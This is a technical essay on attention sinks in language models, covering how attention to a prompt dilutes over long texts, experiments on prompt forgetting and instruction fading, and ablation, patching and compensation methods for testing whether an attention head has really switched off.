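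Suppose a head gives 0.30 of its attention to the first token of the prompt, 0.05 to a full stop in the prompt and 0.05 to the prompt's words. Nine hundred tokens later, these shares are 0.28, 0.045 and 0.005. Total attention to the prompt has fallen by less than a fifth, from 0.40 to 0.33, so a researcher who looks only at the total would miss the tenfold fall in attention to the words. If the sink is a BOS token that the researcher doesn't count as part of the prompt, they can make the opposite error and conclude that the head has stopped using the prompt, when a small amount of attention to a few words with large value vectors may still matter.

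Attention sinks weren't the original cause of the forgetting in Pythia-160m. The forgetting began after 0.3 to 1 billion training tokens, when the first token still received at most 0.3% of the attention in every layer Xiang measured. Even at the end of training, it received only 5% to 10% in layers 5 to 11. In many larger models, the first token receives more than half of the attention, so the mismatch between attention and influence could be worse there.

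### Cancelling the dilution

To test whether dilution causes the forgetting, Xiang raised the logits of the prompt tokens by an amount that grows with the text. For a query at position q and a prompt of P tokens, the added bias is

s × log((q + 1) / P)

where s sets the strength. The bias applies to every prompt token except the first. With a 25-token prompt and s = 1, it is about 3.7 at position 1,000, which multiplies the exponential of each prompt logit by 40. A head that attends evenly would then give the prompt about half of its attention instead of 2.5%. At position 10,000 the factor is 400, and the share is still about half.

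At full strength, the bias nearly stopped the forgetting in the untrained Pythia-160m, where α in layer 11 fell from 0.35 to 0.06. In the trained model, α fell from 0.65 to 0.25. As a control, Xiang applied the same bias to an equally long stretch at the start of the shared text.

| Strength s | α, bias on prompt | Rise in perplexity | α, bias on later text | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
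| 0 | 0.65 | – | 0.65 | – |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.7% | 0.64 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 2.6% | 0.63 | 1.3% |
| 0.75 | 0.36 | 7.1% | 0.59 | 4.2% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 16.1% | 0.53 | 10.3% |

The control makes it unlikely that the prompt's influence lasts longer only because the bias damages the model. At s = 0.75, the bias on the prompt raised perplexity less than the strongest control did but slowed forgetting far more. The control also slowed forgetting somewhat, probably because tokens just after the prompt already contain information from it.

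Xiang also set the adjustment's strength separately for each head, to keep the head's attention to a typical prompt token from falling. In the trained model this reversed the forgetting, with α between −0.12 and −0.01, so the prompt's influence grew slightly as the text got longer. But in the median head, attention to a typical prompt token still fell, at a rate that would leave about a quarter of it after a 64-fold increase in length. The prompt's influence therefore didn't weaken even though attention to it fell, but perplexity rose by at least 140%, so the model was far from its normal state.

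Xiang concludes that dilution is necessary for the forgetting. This is convincing for the untrained networks, because their attention is nearly even and little else could explain the decline. It is less convincing for trained models, because if later queries attended less to the prompt for some other reason, a bias that grows with length would offset that too. The experiment does show that the prompt's influence depends on how much attention the prompt tokens get, even though measured attention is a poor guide to the size of that influence.

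#### Effects on instructions

The same bias can help a chatbot keep to its instructions. Xiang told Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to answer only in French and had it write 2,048 tokens. The proportion of replies entirely in French rose from 31% to 94% with s = 0.5. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version it rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%, but the proportion of replies that discussed the instruction itself in their second half also rose, from 19% to between 56% and 69%.

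A constant bias with the same average strength kept the larger model in French just as well, with less of this echoing. In eight-turn conversations, the two biases also performed about equally, although 32 conversations per condition are too few to detect a small difference. If instructions faded mainly because attention to them is diluted as the reply gets longer, we would expect the growing bias to do clearly better. The results suggest that these models simply benefit from attending more to the system prompt.

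### Fixed text and free generation

Using the same text after both prompts isolates what the model retains from the prompt, but it removes the main way a prompt affects a long reply, which is by shaping the earlier text that the model then continues. Suppose one prompt asks for a story about Marguerite and another for a story about Beatrice. If the same encyclopedia article about bridges follows both, the names appear only in the prompts, so the offset measures how much of that difference the model retains. If the model writes its own story, it can copy the name Marguerite from what it has already written. Changing the name in the prompt at token 500, while keeping the story so far, might then have little effect on the next word, even though the story is about Marguerite only because the original prompt asked for it.

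Xiang tested this by letting small models write freely and training a classifier to guess the prompt from a short stretch of the output. After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer detect one-word changes, paraphrases or differences in genre. It could still tell which language the prompt was in, with 81% accuracy for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 84% for Pythia-160m, compared with 50% for guessing. But when the text after the prompt was fixed, the offset between English and French prompts faded about as fast as the offset from a one-word change. The prompt's language evidently survives in the generated text, where each new word follows others in the same language. Even so, between 4 and 11 of the 32 outputs in each Qwen test switched language.

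Details of the prompt may have been hard to detect because the classifier was given only word counts from at most 32 tokens at a time. A stretch of story without Marguerite's name would look like any other, even if her name came up again a sentence later.

A faded offset also doesn't mean the model can no longer retrieve the prompt. A model reading a Wikipedia passage doesn't need information from an unrelated sentence before it. When a task requires it, models can copy a magic word from far back in the context, as in the experiments by Lin and colleagues. In a preliminary run, Xiang found similar exponents, within 0.1, when the model wrote the shared text from one of the prompts, so the decay doesn't depend on the text being unrelated to the prompt. But this text contained no questions about the prompt either. An instruction such as "end the story with a poem" would be a harder case, because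 the model may write hundreds of tokens that don't reflect the instruction before needing it.

### Evidence from larger models

Xiang, an independent researcher working alone on a laptop, made all of the measurements on models of at most 1.5 billion parameters and texts of about 2,000 tokens. The separation into paths and the tests of the bias on the offset used only Pythia-160m. Larger models have stronger sinks and more layers for the relay, so their exponents could be quite different.

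Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026), in *Production and Perception in LLMs*, used a similar design with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model wrote poems of up to 100 tokens. The researchers then kept the text fixed and recalculated the probability of every token under a different prompt, such as one asking the model to rate the poem instead of writing it. On the fitted curve for Llama-3.1-8B, the average change in probability was about 0.04 at token 10 and 0.02 at token 100. The prompt's influence on the output therefore fell by about half over 90 tokens.

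The pattern differed across the five models. In Llama, the effect of changing the task approached the small effect of rewording the request, but in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B a gap between the two effects remained. A span of 100 tokens is too short to show whether that gap would eventually close.

The largest models tested so far take images as part of the prompt. Sammani and Deligiannis (*Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, 2026) studied eight of them, with 2 to 38 billion parameters. Attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of generated tokens and then declined, even in the head that attended to it most. Partway through the reply, they deleted all of the image's keys and values from the cache. Performance fell only slightly in tests that removed up to 59% of the prompt's tokens, and removing up to 65% on video tasks did not affect it.

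This is better evidence than a falling attention curve because the experimenters removed the image. It suggests that these models have less need for direct access to the image as the reply gets longer. *ReMAP* (2026) supports this with a test that kept the written reasoning fixed but replaced the image with a blank or scrambled one. Replacing the image changed the most likely next token less often as the reasoning went on.

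Both results are consistent with the information from the image still mattering. In the models that Sammani and Deligiannis tested, the question comes after the image, so the cached vectors of the question and the reply can contain information about the image. Deleting the image stops the model from attending to it directly, but the model can still attend to those vectors. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) reports that blocking or replacing the image has a smaller effect after the model has put the relevant content into words. A model that has written down the highest value in a chart may no longer need the chart to finish its answer, but it would need the chart again if the next question were about the lowest value.

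## Which measurements separate a real switch from an apparent one?

No single measurement can separate a real switch from an apparent one. The most reliable approach is to measure the information about content in a head's output at an early and a late step, and to remove that output at each step to see whether the prediction changes. The length of the output vector is a better first clue than the head's attention, but a short vector doesn't prove that the head is unimportant.

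### Scores for inactive heads

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared twelve scores based on six measurements, each used both raw and relative to the average in the head's layer. Two measurements use attention weights: the average attention to the first token, and the entropy of the attention, which is low when a head concentrates on a few tokens. Two use the lengths of value vectors, and two use the length of the head's output. The table shows the largest share of heads that they could zero on MMLU while keeping accuracy within about one point of the original.

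| Model | Heads zeroed, by first-token attention | Heads zeroed, by the best other score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6% | 17.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.0% | 11.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.0% | 9.9% |
| Average of 14 models | 4.6% | 12.2% |

The average length of a head's output, relative to its layer, was the best score for 8 of the 14 models, and first-token attention was best for 3. The gap between the two averages is 7.6% of all heads, so first-token attention missed about three fifths of the heads that the other scores found.

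This comparison slightly favors the other scores, because the last column takes the best of eleven for each model. But output length alone still does much better than first-token attention. In the three models for which an appendix lists output length separately, it identified 8.6% of the heads on average, compared with 2.6% for first-token attention.

One reason for the difference is that the first token isn't always the sink. OLMo-2-7B uses a second sink later in the text, and Qwen2.5-7B tends to use the second token. Another reason is that a threshold on first-token attention depends on the length of the text. To label 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct inactive, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues needed a threshold of 0.077 on MMLU, where prompts are about 3,000 tokens long, but 0.265 on PIQA, where the prompts contain no worked examples. Dilution would produce a difference in this direction.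 The thresholds for relative output length were nearly the same, at 0.457 and 0.435.

With a fixed threshold on first-token attention, dilution can make a head appear to switch on. When the researchers fed OLMo-2 three texts a little at a time, the number of heads that counted as inactive by first-token attention fell as the texts grew. When they measured the length of each head's output vectors instead, the number of inactive heads fluctuated at first and then settled.

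#### What the benchmark leaves out

These results don't show that a head is inactive at a particular step of a reply, because most of the scores average over all positions in the prompt. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues didn't test generation, where wrongly zeroing a single head could ruin the rest of the reply.

In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) removed the one-eighth of attention heads in Qwen3-4B with the highest average attention to the first token. Average accuracy on eight multiple-choice benchmarks barely changed, from 0.649 to 0.643, but accuracy on school mathematics problems, which require the model to write out a solution, fell from 0.861 to 0.317.

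The damage was much smaller in Gemma-3-12B, whose score on the mathematics problems fell from 0.715 to 0.667. Sok and colleagues also removed the same heads for every input, while Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose them separately for each question. Some of the removed heads may therefore have been idle on multiple-choice questions but active while the model wrote a solution. In either case, a multiple-choice average can't replace testing the heads at the step in question.

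### A test for one head at two steps

Suppose a head's attention moves from the prompt to the sink between generated tokens 10 and 500 of the Marguerite story. No published study has run all of the following steps on such a head, but each addresses a known source of error. Both positions should come just before her name. Otherwise, a difference in attention might only mean that the model was predicting different kinds of words.

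1. List every sink at both positions, including delimiters in the generated text.
2. Record the source's logit minus the sink's logit, the gate, the renormalized weights of the content tokens, and the lengths of the content write and the whole output.
3. Zero the head's output at the early position only, and measure the change in the prediction. Do the same at the late position.
4. At the late position, replace the head's content write with its content write from the early position. Researchers call this patching.
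5. Replace the story between the two positions with neutral text of equal length, and repeat the measurements.

Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models*, count a token as a sink if the average attention it receives exceeds the average for the other tokens by a set amount. They needed a rule that works at any position because diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of a text in parallel, have sinks that move during generation. But the rule would also select a content token that many positions need. Checking the length of the token's projected value vector helps to distinguish such a token from a sink, although some sinks have long value vectors.

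**Recording the head's state.** Adding length alone barely changes the gap between the source's logit and the sink's, so a large change in that gap suggests that the query has changed. The renormalized weights show whether the head is still selecting the same content. They also work in models with a learned sink, since *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that the learned term multiplies all of a head's weights by the same gate. The length of the whole output vector can grow while the content write shrinks, as Cunningham and Muça Cirone found when the sink's share was high, so it isn't enough by itself.

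Removing a head means zeroing its output before the matrix that maps the heads' outputs into the residual stream. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) found existing code that instead zeroed part of the attention block's final output, after that matrix had already mixed all the heads together. In GPT-2 small, the effects of this faulty ablation barely correlated with those of the correct one (0.057), and the two methods shared none of their top five heads.

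Accuracy is a poor measure of the effect. GPT-2 small got 0% of Huang's addition problems right, so no ablation could lower its score. It got 99.5% right on a copying task, but removing a head there could make the model much less confident without changing its answer. The probability of the correct token does reflect such changes. For patching, the margin (the correct token's logit minus that of its strongest competitor) is a better measure, because a probability already close to 1 has little room to rise.

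The effect of ablating a head also needs a comparison. Ablating the five heads that mattered most for copying lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.41 on average in new examples, while ablating random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.05. It is unclear whether the five heads are specific to copying, because the evidence that ablating them affects copying more than addition was only suggestive in the main run (p = 0.078) and weaker in a larger one (p = 0.274). In the Marguerite test, zeroing other heads in the layer would show how much damage the loss of an arbitrary head does, and repeating the ablation just before a comma would show whether the effect is specific to her name.

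The neutral text should be about as long as the story, contain about as many delimiters, and end with the same sentence so that the model predicts the same word. Otherwise, the output vector could be shorter for reasons unrelated to what the model wrote. In Llama-3.1-8B without BOS, Peng and colleagues found that the average length of the first layer's attention output vector fell from 0.87 at the first position to 0.63 at position 16 and 0.59 at position 64. They attribute this to averaging more and more value vectors that point in different directions.

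### Three heads with invented numbers

The three heads below start in the same state at token 10. The source is the name in the prompt, and we measure its logit gap relative to BOS, the only sink. Each cell outside the last row gives the values at tokens 10 and 500.

| Measurement | Head A | Head B | Head C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name's logit minus the sink's | −0.9 → −3.5 | −0.9 → −1.5 | −0.9 → −0.9 |
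| Gate | 0.40 → 0.05 | 0.40 → 0.20 | 0.40 → 0.40 |
| Renormalized weight of the name | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.60 → 0.90 | 0.60 → 0.60 |
| Length of the content write | 0.40 → 0.05 | 0.40 → 0.36 | 0.40 → 0.40 |
| Fall in margin when the head is zeroed | 1.2 → 0.1 | 1.2 → 1.1 | 1.2 → 0.1 |
| Same, with later heads held at their normal outputs | 1.5 → 0.2 | 1.5 → 1.4 | 1.5 → 1.5 |
| Change in margin at token 500 from patching | +1.1 | +0.1 | 0 |

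Suppose that zeroing an arbitrary head in the same layer lowers the margin by up to 0.2.

Head A has really switched off at token 500. It writes an eighth as much content information as it did early in the context, and removing it does no more damage than removing an arbitrary head. Patching in its early content write raises the margin by 1.1, so later layers would still respond to this head if its content write were larger.

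Head B's switch is only apparent, because removing the head still lowers the margin by 1.1. Its gate closes by half, which would look like fading on an attention map, but the head now concentrates on the name, whose long value vector keeps the head's write almost as long as before.

Ablation alone would wrongly suggest that head C has switched off. Removing it no longer matters, even though its attention and its content write haven't changed. Holding the later heads at their normal outputs restores the full effect of removing head C, which means those heads compensate when it is missing. By token 500 they might be able to copy the name from the story instead.

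Dilution can't explain what happened to head A, because it would have opened the gate instead of closing it. If head A's gate also closed in the neutral text, the story's content couldn't be the cause, and the position or the final sentence would be more likely.

The next table lists the main combinations of results at the late step, compared with the early one.

| Content write | Effect of removing the head | Further result | Conclusion |
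|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Similar | The top token or the first token's share changed | Apparent switch |
| Similar length, new direction | Any | The renormalized weights changed | The head is copying something else |
| Much shorter | No more than an arbitrary head | Patching restores the effect | Real switch, and the head's output could still matter |
| Much shorter | No more than an arbitrary head | Patching does nothing | The head is off, and more output from it wouldn't help |
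| Much shorter | Still large | Removing only the content write has the same effect | Apparent switch, because the small write still matters |
| Much shorter | Still large | Removing only the content write does little | The prediction depends on the sink's vector, not on content from this head |
| Similar | Much smaller | Holding later heads fixed restores the effect | Apparent switch, because other heads compensate |

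Patching in the early write may have no effect at token 500 because the write comes from a different context and later layers can't use it there. Patching in a content write from a second story, about Beatrice, tests for this. If that patch makes "Beatrice" more likely, later layers can still use what the head supplies. If neither patch has an effect, the result doesn't show whether the model no longer needs the head or later layers can't use writes from another context.

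A head can switch off for a single token, so measuring one pair of positions isn't enough to show that it has switched off for the rest of the reply. That claim needs the same result at many late positions where the head's information would be useful.

### Interventions on the sink

It is tempting to test whether a head is really off by removing the sink and seeing what the head does. But this changes the head, often drastically, and the result depends on how the experimenter removes the sink. For head A at token 500, the options have very different effects:

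| Intervention | Length of the content write |
|---|---|
| None | 0.05 |
| Setting the sink's value vector to zero | 0.05 |
| Zeroing the head's output | 0 |
| Spreading the sink's attention evenly over the last 64 tokens | About 0.46 |
| Masking the sink, so that softmax gives its attention to content | 1.00 |

The figure of 0.46 assumes value vectors of length 1 with pairwise cosines of 0.2, as in an earlier example.

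#### Masking and deleting

Masking the sink makes head A write twenty times as much about content as before. If predictions then collapse, this shows that the model fails when heads suddenly write much more, not that the sink carried information. Rulli and colleagues masked the top-ranked sink in each head of Llama-3.1-8B during generation. Accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.02 on school mathematics and from 0.66 to 0 on programming problems. In LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model, similar masking only lowered the mathematics score from 0.76 to 0.75.

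For Llama, the token to mask was chosen using only the latest position's attention. In a head that attends mostly to one content word, this procedure could mask that word instead of a sink, so some of the collapse may come from lost content.

Deleting BOS from the text is a different intervention, because another sink may form. Peng and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on short texts with and without BOS. Excluding the first two layers, 95.4% of heads had a sink on the first token in both cases. If deleting BOS changes little in this model, the experimenter has learned almost nothing about what happens without a sink.

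In Mistral-7B, by contrast, deleting BOS reduced the first-position percentage over all layers from 87% to 2%, and the prediction loss improved slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39. This doesn't establish that Mistral can do without a sink, because the measurement covers only the first position and attention could have moved to a delimiter. The small models that Barbero and colleagues trained with BOS always in front also lost their sink without it, but their predictions became much worse. The effect of deleting BOS therefore has to be measured separately for each model, along with where the attention goes.

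#### Respreading the sink's attention

Oskin found that respreading a head's sink attention does more harm than zeroing the head, which shows why an attention map without a sink isn't a more accurate picture of the head.

The reason may be that zeroing head A removes a content write of length only 0.05, while respreading adds a vector almost nine times as long that represents only an average of recent words.

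The result has two weaknesses as evidence about sinks. In layer 0, one of the two layers tested, sinks received only 35% to 39% of the attention, so the typical head there was far from closed. And because Oskin defined sinks so broadly, respreading may also have taken attention from useful words, which would also harm predictions. Repeating the test with only BOS and nearly empty delimiters counted as sinks would separate the two effects.

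### Zeroing a head or replacing it with its average

A head's output at one position is its average output plus a part that varies with the text. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses this decomposition to explain why two common ablations can give different results. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation replaces the output with the average, which removes only the varying part.

The distinction matters most for heads that usually attend to a sink. Their average output includes nearly all of the sink's value vector, so zero ablation can do damage just by removing that vector. Mean ablation keeps most of it but can add content when a head is closed. For example, if a head's gate averages 0.20 but is 0.05 at the late step, the average output may contain more content than the output it replaces.

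The simplest solution is to subtract only the part of the head's output that comes from content tokens and leave the sink's part in place. This directly tests whether the information from those tokens matters at that step.

Zero ablation and mean ablation sometimes give similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five most important heads for school mathematics from Llama-3.1-8B, which lowered performance by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation. These heads were selected because removing them does great damage, so the part of their output that varies probably accounts for most of their effect. Heads that mostly attend to a sink could behave differently. In preliminary tests for *Thinking Sparks!*, mean ablation often hardly distinguished between groups of heads.

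### Compensation by other heads

Ablation can also make an important head look inactive. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Removing three heads that help produce "Mary" changed the original 2.57 margin between the two names by only 0.28, because eight backup heads made up for the loss. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added together.

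To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measured how much the effect of removing each head grows once the main heads are gone. Ranking heads by this increase identified the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that examined only the intact model. When they removed the main heads while holding the heads they had found at their normal outputs, the margin fell sharply. The test of head C uses the same technique.

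A related method records every attention weight in a normal run and reuses those weights in the ablated run, so later heads can't shift their attention, although their value vectors can still change. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025), this method and ordinary zeroing gave similar results. If they gave different results for a head in the Marguerite story, shifts in later heads' attention would account for part of the ablation's effect.

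#### Backups and counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components said to compensate for a failed head are active all along, although the word "compensation" suggests that they become active only when the head fails. On this view, a later component, which they call a counterweight, constantly opposes the head's output in proportion to the size of that output. Removing the head also removes this opposition, so the prediction changes less than expected.

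They tested this on questions about whether a statement is true, using four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, they varied the one or two neurons that contributed most to the answer between their normal value and their value for a statement with the opposite answer. For 68 of 81 later components, the contribution to the answer changed approximately linearly with the size of this change. Of these, 52 were counterweights. The fitted lines also predicted the results for intermediate amounts they had left out of the fit.

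*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) also found a gradual response. As the experimenters removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time, backup heads contributed more, while heads that suppress copying lost nearly all of their effect. But the backup heads didn't respond the same way when the experimenters removed only the retrieval heads' direct input to them, so their response must depend partly on components in between.

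The difference between a counterweight and a backup matters when comparing an early step with a late one. If a counterweight cancels 40% of whatever a head contributes, ablation understates the head's contribution by 40% at both steps, so the ratio between the two effects is still correct. But if a backup becomes active only late in the reply, as with head C, the effect of ablation can fall to almost nothing even though the head's output stays the same.

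Counterweights would also respond when a head closes without any intervention, since its output shrinks then too. This is plausible because the straight-line results cover the range of values that occur naturally. However, Ahmad and colleagues changed individual neurons and measured a single answer token, so nobody has yet shown this response for a head whose sink share rises during a long reply.
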